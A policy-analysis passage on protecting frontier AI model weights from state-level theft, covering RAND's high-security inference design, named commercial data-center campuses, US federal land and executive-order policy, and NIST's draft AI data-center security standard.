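RAND writes that the facilities "can be implemented today using proven technologies". This is surprising because RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cited RAND's 2024 study for the view that protecting weights from the most capable states could take many years. RAND's two positions are compatible if it now means a site that gives up most of what a normal AI service does. But RAND also calls on others to begin detailed design and prototyping, so "today" evidently means that work can start now with known components.

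Some of those components are more proven than others.

| Component | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data diodes | Commercial products and decades of use | Little, apart from a trustworthy supplier |
| Verified software | Small kernels, including one in a helicopter | Proofs for this site's own protocols |
| Release of weights only to approved hardware | A developer preview | Resistance to physical attacks |
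| Tamper-resistant hardware | Products for ordinary threats | Products that can withstand a state |
| Inference-only accelerator | A proposal | The chip |

The third row covers how a model gets into the site. A courier can deliver the model on an encrypted drive, but a system must check the site's machines before releasing the key to them. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes such a system from the company OPAQUE. A program on the receiving machine requests a challenge, a number used only once, from a key broker. The processor and, if required, the accelerator then sign a statement that links this challenge to the exact software they are running. The broker sends the key only if the signatures and software match what the model's owner approved.

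OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers. Its public test suite uses made-up certificates and doesn't check the accelerator's signatures, so passing it shows only that the logic works. The system can't distinguish a genuine chip from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key, and researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such chips. The exchange also needs a two-way connection, so a site behind diodes would have to keep the key broker inside or have people carry the messages.

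Tamper resistance is probably the largest gap. The usual US standard for cryptographic hardware, FIPS 140-3, wasn't written with state attackers in mind. Gekker and colleagues want enclosures that detect an intrusion, erase their keys, and resist attackers who measure power use or radio signals. Leading firms estimated that developing such enclosures would take 18 months to four years. Counting from July 2026, they would arrive between early 2028 and mid-2030. A site that opened earlier would have to depend more on walls and on the people who guard and inspect it.

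Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a complete site of this kind, and no good public figure exists for its cost. Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars is for full-scale facilities, and a pilot could be much smaller. A model with two terabytes of weights would fit into 16 accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each, leaving about a third of the memory for the calculations. Those 16 could probably handle the illustration's 10,000 questions a day, or about 230 tokens of answers per second, even if the model reasoned at ten times that length before answering. At an assumed $50,000 each, the accelerators would cost $800,000. The shielded building, custom electronics, proofs and guards would cost far more, and most of that spending would be the same whether the site answered ten questions a day or 10,000.

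## Commercial campuses announced since 2024

While RAND was developing a paper design for an inference site, AI companies and their landlords built some of the largest computing sites in the world. Epoch AI, a research group, uses satellite images and permits to track 96 AI data centers, whose computing equipment can draw a total of 15.1 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads raise that to 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of about 11.

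The owners often call these campuses purpose-built, and they are purpose-built for AI work. It is much harder to find out whether they were also designed to keep out a foreign intelligence service. The table lists five American projects and one in Abu Dhabi.

| Campus | Announced | From start of work to first use | Power | Owner of the chips | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | June 2024 | 122 days, by Elon Musk's count | Over 300 MW | SpaceX, which bought xAI | Anthropic, since May 2026 |
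| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | January 2025 | About 15 months | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Fairwater, Atlanta | November 2025 | Not stated by Microsoft | 636 MW | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Project Rainier, Indiana | December 2024 | About 16 months | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Lake Mariner, New York (Fluidstack) | November 2025 | Just under 12 months | 42 MW in August 2026 | AI XPV Platform | Probably Anthropic |
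| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | May 2025 | First 200 MW due in third quarter of 2026; opening unconfirmed | 1,000 MW planned | Not stated | OpenAI and Oracle to operate it |

The power figures for Abilene, Atlanta, Indiana and New York are Epoch AI's estimates and cover only the computing equipment. Anthropic gave the figure for Colossus 1.

### What the owners have published about security

Microsoft has published the most about its design. Its posts on the Fairwater sites cover the foundation piles, the coolant loop and the racks in two-storey halls, but mention security only briefly. *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* lists "advanced security" among the features of the storage system and ends with a promise that the resulting intelligence will be "secure". The posts don't cover guards, staff vetting or the inspection of equipment.

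Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion investment in data centers with Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York. It described the sites as custom built for efficiency and did not mention their security. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* (May 2026), Anthropic promised to expand abroad only in democratic countries where its supply chain of hardware, networks and buildings "will be secure". It did not explain how it would check this.

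Amazon makes the broadest claim, saying it offers "unmatched" security, along with performance and reliability, because it designs its own chips, servers and networks. The official launch statement for Stargate UAE, *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), named Cisco as the supplier of "zero-trust security". Google's BeyondCorp is an example of that approach. Public accounts of Colossus and Abilene are about speed, power and money. Nothing specific seems to be public about who guards those sites, inspects the equipment or vets the staff.

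The sites may still be protected, since publishing a network layout or guard schedule would help an attacker, and large cloud companies routinely have fences, cameras and badge checks at their data centers. But Anthropic has given one indirect sign that security did not come first. It added the physical security of data centers to its list of improvements in October 2026, 11 months after it announced the Fluidstack sites and about five months after the first building in New York probably opened. The company may have had private plans earlier, but if those plans had shaped the buildings, it would be odd to list the subject so late.

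### A converted factory with a competitor's model inside

Musk's xAI put its Colossus cluster in an abandoned Electrolux factory, which had plenty of floor space and 15 megawatts of industrial power, as R&D World reported. According to Wikipedia, the head of the Memphis chamber of commerce told Forbes that Musk chose the site in about a week. Fortune (2024) wrote that city officials approved the project with "extreme haste".

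Musk wrote that building xAI's cluster took 122 days "from start to finish" (Michigan Public, 2024). His count must leave something out, because more than 122 days passed between xAI choosing the factory in March 2024 and switching on the cluster around the beginning of September. xAI installed 100,000 accelerators, then doubled the number in another 92 days. Lockwood's notes on supercomputers cite NVIDIA's statement that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

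That schedule left little time for checking equipment on site. At eight accelerators to a server, the first 100,000 would fill 12,500 servers. Fifty inspectors working separately, at an hour per server, would need more than six working weeks. xAI could have inspected the servers at the supplier's factory instead, or checked only a sample. A household appliance factory also doesn't need soundproof or radio-shielded walls, so xAI would have had to add them.

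In May 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a cluster of over 220,000 accelerators, from SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. xAI continued to use a newer cluster, Colossus 2. Anthropic said the extra capacity would serve its Pro and Max subscribers. Serving them from Colossus 1 requires Anthropic to load its model weights into accelerators in a building that belongs to a direct competitor.

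Anthropic hasn't explained how it keeps the landlord's technicians away from the model weights. Encryption features in the chips may help, but not reliably against someone with physical access to the hardware. Anthropic's own reporting had named its mix of providers as a risk, and the deal adds to that mix.

Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). This makes long-term improvements unlikely, because SpaceX has little reason to spend years shielding a hall for a tenant who could leave in three months, and the tenant has little reason to pay for it.

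### Six companies and one wall

Ownership is more complicated at Abilene. Crusoe (2025) announced that it was funding the campus with two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, through a $15 billion joint venture. Crusoe also builds and operates the campus, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. Heise's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that the wider site is named after Lancium, which shares responsibility for the power supply with Crusoe. Oracle owns the computers, and OpenAI uses them.

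If OpenAI wanted one hall at Abilene shielded against eavesdropping, it would have to ask Oracle, which would have to negotiate with the joint venture. Crusoe would have to redesign the hall, and the investors would want to know who pays if OpenAI leaves. Vetting the technicians would be similarly complicated, since they may work for Crusoe, Oracle or a subcontractor. OpenAI has not said whether the data center measures it proposed in May 2024, a month before construction began, apply at Abilene.

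OpenAI also can't choose who occupies the land next to its Abilene campus. It had planned to expand the campus to 2.1 gigawatts but backed out in early 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled as firm can't reach terms*, Bloomberg attributed this to a breakdown over financing and to OpenAI's changing forecasts. Microsoft then took the adjacent site, where Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects 672 megawatts of computing equipment by the end of 2027. Crusoe is the developer of both sites, so contractors working on one may soon have a reason to enter the other.

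The Fluidstack project was Anthropic's first large data center project that did not go through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). It still involves many companies. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* describes a site at a former coal plant on Lake Ontario, where TeraWulf develops the buildings, Fluidstack leases them, AI XPV Platform owns the Google-designed chips, and Anthropic is probably the user.

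Crews began clearing the land for the first building in June 2025, five months before Anthropic announced the project. Anthropic may have been involved in the design by then. If not, it took over a building that others had already planned, and "custom built" would mainly describe what went inside.

Amazon and Microsoft have a much simpler arrangement, which is their best security argument. Amazon owns the Project Rainier campus in Indiana, the chips in it and the design of those chips. Digital Watch's *Trainium2 power surges as AWS’s Project Rainier enters service for Anthropic* describes this as control from chip to data center, but credits it with reliability and efficiency rather than security. Amazon could design attestation into a future chip itself, as Google did with Titan, and could change a wall or a vetting rule without another owner's approval.

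But Amazon has that control, and Anthropic is its customer. Anthropic also runs its models on Google's and NVIDIA's chips, so it would need the right features from all three chip designers for all its hardware to keep weights safe on a compromised server.

### Crews, transformers and air vents

Building at this speed takes thousands of workers. Microsoft had more than 3,000 on site in Wisconsin on peak days, according to its *Made in Wisconsin*. Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI campus in Abilene moves to phase two* reported that the developers at Abilene expected nearly 5,000 at the peak. Crusoe later thanked 7,000 people who came to the Abilene site every day, according to W.Media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*.

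The Soviet Union used 30 watchers for every 100 workers when it built its embassy in Washington. At that ratio, Abilene would have needed 2,100 watchers for its 7,000 workers. An American developer is in less danger than the United States was when it built its embassy in Moscow, because the developer chooses its own contractors. But a foreign intelligence service would need to recruit or place only one of the 7,000 workers while the cable ducts were still open.

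Operating a finished site takes far fewer people than building it. Microsoft expected to employ about 500 in Wisconsin once the first data center was fully running. A company could vet that many people thoroughly, even if it started years after opening, but it can watch the construction crew only while they are building the site.

The electrical equipment also stays in place for a long time. The United States imports most of its large transformers, which can last for decades. Data centers often have generators, batteries and power controls too. Much of this equipment contains small computers that the manufacturer can reach for maintenance if they are on a network. An attacker who controls them could shut down the site, and detailed power measurements could reveal something about what the chips are doing.

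The US Commerce Department drafted a rule to restrict sales of Chinese equipment for American data centers. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Trump administration shelved the rule in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing. Each buyer therefore decides whether to use Chinese equipment, and those short of transformers may buy whatever is available.

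Microsoft left out some of this equipment in Atlanta. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) says the local grid was reliable enough to do without on-site generators and battery backup for the accelerators, which saved money and time. Less imported equipment means fewer places to hide an implant, but without backup power, a saboteur who cuts off the grid also stops the training.

The choice of cooling affects how easily an owner could add shielding later. Fairwater uses liquid in a closed loop, so the hall needs openings mainly for pipes. The Indiana campus cools its servers directly with air, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Each large air opening in a continuous radio shield needs a special vent that lets air through but blocks the signal. An owner could install these vents during construction, but adding them to 18 working buildings would be much harder, and the vents might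 reduce the airflow the servers need.

Some decisions are still open. Epoch AI expects 14 more buildings in Indiana to begin operating in March 2028, but its June 2026 satellite images still showed bare land there. The other Stargate sites in the United States are further along. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists five sites of at least 1.2 gigawatts each that should be complete by the end of 2028. Builders had started work on all five by early 2026. These are therefore the buildings laboratories would have at the SL5 Task Force's target date of 2028 or 2029.

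### One training run in several states

Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites to work together. A dedicated fiber network connects Atlanta with Wisconsin, older AI supercomputers and eventually other sites, so they can all work on one training job. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* attributes this design to land and electricity needs, since no single place had enough of both. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft technology executive, said that training the largest models now required equipment from several data centers.

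This is a difficult design to reconcile with an egress limit. During training, each accelerator works on its own share of the data, exchanges results with the others, and updates the model at the same time as they do. Two sites can each add up their own results first, but then they have to exchange the totals, which contain one number for every weight in the model. If the model has *N* weights, each number takes up *b* bytes and the sites make one exchange every *s* seconds, the connection has to carry

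*R* = 8*Nb* / *s* bits per second

in each direction. For a model with a trillion weights, two bytes per number and an exchange every ten seconds, that is 1.6 terabits per second. Engineers can reduce the traffic by compressing the numbers or exchanging them less often, and Microsoft hasn't published exactly how it does this. But in this example, a thief who managed to redirect the connection could receive a complete copy of the weights in ten seconds.

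Security would then depend on the encryption and on the machines at both ends. The draft SL5 standard avoids this by keeping each weight enclave inside one facility.

Microsoft could disconnect one Fairwater site and use it as an enclave, but it would lose much of what it paid for. It wants to move work freely between sites so that chips don't stand idle, and an air-gapped site couldn't share its spare chips. Inside each site, a single flat network connects hundreds of thousands of accelerators with as few steps between them as possible. "Flat" describes the wiring, and Microsoft may well separate users by other means. It has to separate them somehow, because OpenAI, Microsoft's own AI researchers and its Copilot products all use the Fairwater network.

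In a report summarised in SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*, Lava Labs found that the fast connections between accelerators are often unencrypted and poorly monitored, although the equipment on them has extensive privileges. Lava Labs named no campus, so its findings may not apply to Microsoft.

Amazon's Project Rainier is also spread across Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi, according to a person familiar with the project cited in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). Most of its chips ran finished models, which doesn't require a fast link between states. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic has also trained a single model across the three states.

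A developer can still train a very large model in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has computing power equivalent to about 1.1 million NVIDIA H100 accelerators, and the Indiana campus about 818,000. A developer could therefore confine its most valuable training to a single campus and still have plenty of capacity for now, using its other sites for less sensitive work. This restriction would become a greater disadvantage if competitors got better models by combining several campuses.

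### Campuses abroad

Stargate UAE has most of the same features, but it is hosted by a foreign country. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is building it through its subsidiary Khazna. In October 2025, G42 expected to finish the whole one-gigawatt cluster in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported that more than 5,000 people were working on the first phase by December.

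In June 2025, a month after the partners announced the campus, US officials had still not decided on the security conditions for exporting the chips, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. By the time the US government approved exports to G42, the partners had already chosen the location and the builder.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes how the risks differ at an overseas site. Spies might find it easier to work there, and the host government poses two further risks that shielding and vetting do little to address. Its laws may let it demand data or changes in how the site operates. It could also use the campus as leverage in a dispute, because the owner can't easily move a gigawatt of equipment elsewhere.

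A campus abroad may also be within range of an enemy's weapons. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. The strikes cut off power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Brookings points out that reinforced buildings and air defenses are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. This is a reason not to put everything at one site, even though a single site is better for preventing theft. A developer could keep encrypted backups of the weights elsewhere, but it couldn't quickly replace destroyed accelerators.

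Brookings wants to work out which tasks are acceptable in which countries, and doesn't oppose foreign sites in general. This first paper only lays out the questions. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google itself builds data centers abroad. Separating tasks by country is sensible, but running finished models abroad isn't automatically safe, because the weights are as valuable there as at home unless the developer sends only weaker models.

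Shah and Feldman are more worried about shared buildings, where an American company may rent racks next to a Chinese one. Such buildings make up more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers but only about a fifth of global computing capacity. Short-term contractors often replace servers there, and someone with regular access could plant a listening device or swap a component. Landlords rarely tell tenants who else is in the building. The danger is plausible, but Shah and Feldman give no example of a model stolen this way and don't show how often it happens.

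The large campuses are less exposed to the risks of sharing a building with other tenants. Amazon's Indiana site has one main user, and no one there rents out a few racks to outside customers. Shared buildings are a greater concern for copies of models that developers place close to customers in cities such as Singapore, where space is scarce and tenants have little choice of building.

### The cost of waiting

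Anthropic had planned for its usage and revenue to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter of 2026 they grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Customers ran into usage limits and complained. Anthropic had already chosen Fluidstack for its "exceptional agility", and a few months later it rented a competitor's data center that was available immediately.

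Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day, for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. It presumably expects to gain at least that much from using it. At that rate, if security work delayed a similar amount of capacity by three months, the delay would cost roughly $3.75 billion.

The delay pays off for the developer only if

Δ*p* × *H* > *d* × *R*,

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the probability of theft, *H* is the harm that the developer itself would suffer, *d* is the delay in months and *R* is the value of a month. If three months of extra work lowered the probability of theft by ten percentage points, the theft would have to cost the developer more than $37.5 billion. That is possible for a company of Anthropic's size. But managers would be weighing a loss that no AI developer has publicly reported against customers who are complaining today. The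 harm to everyone else, which Nevo gives as a reason for public funding, doesn't enter the calculation at all.

Security measures that cost money but don't delay the opening look cheap by comparison. The 2,100 watchers for a crew the size of Abilene's would cost $210 million a year, assuming $100,000 each, which is about five days of Anthropic's rent. Builders therefore have good reason to pay for measures that run alongside construction, such as guards or inspectors in a transformer factory, but much less reason to accept measures that delay the opening, such as clearing every worker in advance or waiting for a better chip.

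A developer that wanted to wait might lose the site to another company. When OpenAI gave up the expansion at Abilene, NVIDIA and Meta reportedly showed interest before Microsoft took it. As long as several companies compete for each site, landlords can pick the tenant with the fewest special requirements.

Ordinary subscribers can't tell whether an answer comes from a shielded data hall, and they have no obvious reason to pay more if it does. But Anthropic says customers such as banks, hospitals and governments increasingly need their data processed in their own region, and it is adding capacity in Asia and Europe to serve them. This may protect the customers' data, but it also puts copies of the model weights in more buildings and countries.

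## Government sites and standards for high-security AI data centers

A developer that spends three extra months securing a campus falls behind rivals that don't. The US government could offset that disadvantage, because it owns land with access to power, issues permits and buys a great deal of AI. In his last week in office, President Joe Biden issued an executive order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), that offered federal land to developers with security conditions attached. Donald Trump's administration has kept the offer of land but dropped those conditions. It has asked for security standards separately, mainly for data centers that serve the military and the intelligence agencies.

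### Biden's conditions

Biden's order of January 14, 2025 told the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites they could lease to private companies. The companies would build data centers that could train leading models, pay all the costs, and secure enough new clean power to run them. The target was to start construction by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

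Applicants had to submit a plan for protecting the site, including rules on which people and materials could enter. The departments then had to weigh each applicant's security measures as one of 16 criteria. The lease would require the winner to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These standards would cover everything at the site, expressly including model weights.

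Under the lease, tenants would also have to report who had invested in the site or the models, and the departments could exclude investors and partners on national security grounds. Tenants would have to cooperate with the AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, in testing their models for dangerous abilities.

The timing was good because companies would have known about these conditions before starting construction. But the order didn't contain the standards. It required NIST to choose suitable ones from those available, and none existed for AI data centers, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the US think tank IAPS. Applicants would also have had only 30 days to respond to a solicitation, which is very little time to plan how to protect a campus from state attackers.

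One condition worked against security. Tenants had to plan to offer start-ups, on equal terms, computing capacity they weren't using for frontier training, which would have brought outside customers onto the same site as the weights. The order also applied only to companies that chose federal land, so a developer that disliked the terms could lease private land instead.

### What Trump kept

Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025. His own order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers loans, grants, tax incentives and faster environmental reviews. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power, or if it protects national security, so projects can qualify without a national security purpose. The Energy and Interior Departments still offer sites, and the Defense Department can lease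 land on military bases. The order sets no security standards for the tenants.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* came out at the same time. It predicts that agencies will use AI with some of the government's most sensitive data, and says that the data centers involved must be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That wording is close to RAND's description of the SL5 attacker. The plan recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST lead the development of new technical standards, and that agencies make more use of classified computing. As the law firm Latham & Watkins noted, the plan doesn't formally bind agencies or companies.

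| Document | Who had to act | Security content | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, January 2025 | Companies leasing federal land for frontier data centers | Security plans, standards covering weights, checks on investors, model testing | Nothing; Trump revoked it after six months |
| Trump's order, July 2025 | Federal agencies | None for tenants | Offers of land, money and faster permits |
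| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Nobody; it makes recommendations to agencies | State-resistant data centers for military and intelligence use | A draft publication from NIST |

Biden's conditions applied to sites where companies would train models, while the Action Plan's high-security data centers are for models that agencies already use. Like RAND's inference design, these data centers do not protect the laboratory that trained the model. Since July 2025, neither the order nor the plan has required a private developer to protect its training cluster from attacks by a state.

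### Special compute zones

The Institute for Progress (IFP), which also published Nevo's plan for a national sprint, considered even Biden's security requirements insufficient. In 2025, it proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could build AI clusters of at least five gigawatts. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants, and in return the companies would commit to protecting their models.

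Like Nevo, IFP argues that competition makes companies underinvest in security. Companies also lack expertise that the intelligence agencies could provide. The government therefore has to give them a strong enough incentive to invest more, and IFP thinks faster access to power is the best one it can offer.

IFP's per-chip cost figures support this. It put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 per accelerator, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity cost roughly $560 a year, about 5 percent of that annual figure. A developer therefore cares far more about getting power early than about getting it cheaply. If security work delays a campus by three months but government help brings the power connection forward by nine, the campus opens six months earlier than it would have with neither.

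A five-gigawatt zone would also fit the draft SL5 standard, which keeps each weight enclave within one facility. A developer with that much power in one place has less reason to spread a training run across several states, though a single attack could then do more damage.

Trading government help for security works only if companies can't get the same help without the security. Trump's order gave builders much of what IFP wanted for them, including faster permits, financial support and no requirement for clean power, but did not require them to protect models in return. A later administration that wants to add such a requirement will have to take away benefits that companies already have or offer new ones.

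### Four sites from the nuclear program

The Department of Energy identified 16 possible sites for AI data centers in April 2025. It then chose four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four belong or used to belong to the country's nuclear research and weapons programs. Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants* reported that the department might finish choosing developers by the end of 2025.

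Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) reported that the Department of Energy requested proposals for three of the sites in September 2025, with Paducah to follow. The known selections came in July 2026.

| Site | Developer | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|
| Savannah River | A consortium led by Amentum | Chosen on July 20, 2026 to negotiate a lease |
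| Paducah | Brookfield and NextEra Energy, by one account | Partnership announced on July 29, 2026 |
| Oak Ridge | Apparently none announced | Request for proposals in September 2025 |
| Idaho | Apparently none announced | Request for proposals in September 2025 |

At Savannah River, Amentum, an engineering contractor, would build a one-gigawatt data center. About two gigawatts of new on-site plants would power it, first with gas and later with nuclear energy. NNSA, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, stressed that it had not yet awarded a lease (NNSA, 2026). Any agreement has to pass safety and security evaluations, but NNSA did not explain in its announcement what they cover.

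Tamborrino (2026) reported in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* that the Paducah campus would stand on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. Park (2026) named the developers in *DOE Is Converting Its Own Cold War Uranium Sites* and added that the project had no announced AI customer, no construction start date and no final contracts. Park's outlet appears to use AI programs as reporters, so these details need confirmation.

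Neither Trump's order nor NNSA's announcement commits to requiring tenants to protect model weights. The announcement is mainly about power, speed and the use of federal land. The solicitations may contain security terms that the public announcements leave out.

### What federal land can and can't do

A nuclear site does have some advantages. It may already have guards, fences and a wide strip of empty land around its buildings. The distance makes eavesdropping harder. Suppose the boundary is three kilometres from the data hall. An eavesdropper there receives (10 / 3,000)², or about one 90,000th, of the power that reaches someone ten metres away. That is a reduction of

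10 log₁₀ 90,000 ≈ 50 decibels.

The land would therefore weaken signals reaching someone outside the fence by about half of the 100 decibels specified in the draft SL5 standard. The remaining 50 decibels still represent a factor of 100,000. The land would not protect against a receiver that a builder had hidden in the wall, or a signal that travels out along a power cable.

Vetting construction workers is a problem on federal land too. The Department of Energy expects the Paducah project to create about 8,000 construction jobs, about as many as Abilene had, and 600 permanent ones (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). The government could reasonably put the 600 permanent staff through its own clearance process, which a private landlord can't do, but clearing 8,000 temporary workers before they start would delay the project considerably.

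Ownership is also as complicated as at the commercial campuses. At Savannah River, the government owns the land and Amentum is negotiating the lease. DC BLOX, which has 23 data centers in operation or development in the American Southeast, is the digital infrastructure partner, and other companies will supply the power. NNSA hasn't named an AI developer. If a developer joins after the design is finished, it will have had no say in the walls, cooling or suppliers, even though its weights are what need protection, and it will have to retrofit anything it wants to add.

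The government hadn't signed either lease when it announced the projects, so it still has a chance to require shielding, inspections in suppliers' factories and a separate network in the contracts, as Biden's order would have allowed. Adding these requirements now would cause some delay and arguments with the developers, but adding them after construction might mean taking apart a working data center.

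### Commercial models on classified networks

Some commercial models already run on networks without an internet connection. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had set up an isolated version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies. The project was a retrofit that took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. The model could read files that users gave it but couldn't learn from them or search the internet. About 10,000 people could in theory use it. The agencies still had to test and accredit it after Microsoft switched it on.

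OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, and the isolated version arrived almost 14 months later. The delay for GPT-4o was shorter, at about eight months. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and DefenseScoop reported in January 2025 that it had gained approval for Microsoft's top-secret cloud. By then, OpenAI was already selling a newer kind of model that reasons at length before it answers.

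Amazon has more experience with such networks. It opened a cloud region, a group of data centers, for top-secret data in 2014 and another for secret data in 2017. Its GovCloud regions handle sensitive but unclassified work, and customers can reach them over the internet. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the government and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across all three types of region, with construction due to begin in 2026. Even if only part of that capacity is isolated, the plan suggests that companies can build accredited sites on a commercial scale when a customer pays for them.

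These clouds provide accredited buildings, cleared staff and tested procedures for moving data in and out, which an AI developer would otherwise have to arrange itself. However, their main purpose is to protect the government's data. Model weights stored there get the same protection, but this is of limited use to the developer if another copy is serving the public from an ordinary data center.

The delays are a more serious objection to copying this arrangement for research. A government official has to approve a classified system before it handles secret data, and major changes usually need another review. An agency can keep getting useful work from an old model while it waits eight months for a better one, but a laboratory would soon fall behind if it had to wait even a week for approval of each change to its training code.

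One way to reduce the wait is continuous authorization, in which the US Defense Department approves how a team develops and monitors its software, and the team can then release new versions without a full review of each. Something similar could work for training code if the automated checks were good enough. It wouldn't speed up the approval of a new building or accelerator, but a developer can plan for those years ahead.

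Accreditation also doesn't guarantee security. IAPS points out that foreign states frequently breach even high-security government systems. Insiders have breached them too, as when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a large number of secret files in 2013 despite the agency's cleared staff, guarded buildings and classified networks. Because a clearance mainly reduces the chance of hiring a spy, a developer that adopted all of the government's rules would still need an egress limit and two-person control over its weights.

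### Standards written for other data centers

An official who wants to add security terms to a lease needs a standard to cite. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared the most common standards with the needs of a data center where one company trains frontier models. They included NIST SP 800-53 and ISO 27001, which Anthropic is certified under. Its main finding was that these standards were not designed for AI training, though it considered many of their controls a necessary foundation.

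One reason is that ordinary standards call for firewalls and scanners at the edge of a data center, on the assumption that most of the danger lies in traffic entering and leaving it. In a training cluster, most of the traffic runs between accelerators inside the building, over networks with no points for inspecting it. If 100,000 accelerators each exchanged data at 400 gigabits per second, the total would be 40 petabits per second. Inspecting it all would take 40,000 devices that could each handle a terabit per second.

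The foundation also found that existing standards don't cover access to checkpoints well enough, even though each checkpoint is a full copy of the model. A training run that saves one every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 copies unless someone deletes the old ones. The foundation recommended that operators guard checkpoint storage as strictly as their most privileged systems.

The foundation also warned about the management network, which technicians use to control servers remotely and update firmware. An intruder there can move across the whole cluster. Responding to an intrusion is also harder, because shutting down a cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time.

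According to the foundation, laboratories and data center operators must therefore either treat an AI cluster like an ordinary data center or invent their own controls without a proven way to assess them. The foundation recommended starting from NIST's strictest general set of controls and adding what AI clusters need. The draft SL5 standard, which appeared a month later, took much the same approach. For existing sites, the finding means that a certificate under a common standard is weak evidence that a state could not steal the weights.

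### NIST's draft

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST published in July as SP 800-239, is the first step toward the standards that the Action Plan called for. It starts from NIST's existing security guidance for high-performance computing (HPC), the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations. It divides an AI data center into the same four zones as an HPC system and examines how each differs from its HPC counterpart.

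| Zone | What it does | Main differences from an HPC system |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Trains and runs models | Accelerators packed more densely, many chip designs, and far more data moving between chips |
| Data storage | Keeps datasets and models | Much more unstructured data, and frequent exchanges with outside systems |
| Access | Connects users, administrators and outside data sources | A gateway that receives requests for the model, which exposes the zone to more attacks |
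| Management | Schedules jobs, manages accounts and keeps logs | More monitoring of data, requests and answers |

The draft lists 14 groups of threats and challenges. Guo and Tomlinson consider firmware tampering among the most serious. They also describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centers. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to protect the site from both. Anthropic's use of SpaceX's Colossus 1 is an example.

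Their recommendations are fairly general:

- Guard the access zone closely, and log requests and answers so that staff can spot attempts to imitate the model.
- Monitor who uses data and models, and how programs communicate inside the cluster.
- Check every user, device and program continuously, and combine this with hardware that verifies software and keeps data encrypted during processing.
- Require a person's approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.
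- Design training jobs to continue when chips fail.
- Build security and its verification into the data center from the start.

The last recommendation bears directly on the choice between new and old sites. Guo and Tomlinson write that early design lowers the cost of fixing problems later. IAPS, whose study drew on interviews and advice from 21 experts, agrees that adding security afterward is more expensive and sometimes impossible. These are informed opinions, and they fit the experience with the Moscow embassy, but the NIST draft doesn't compare the costs of an actual new site and retrofit.

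The draft is weaker on state attackers. It names them as a threat to the access zone and as possible saboteurs of hardware, but it doesn't grade attackers by strength as RAND does, or say which measures would stop a state. It mentions that some high-security sites can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves, but doesn't suggest a limit. It also says that confidential computing shields data from the data center's operator, although chip vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats it covers.

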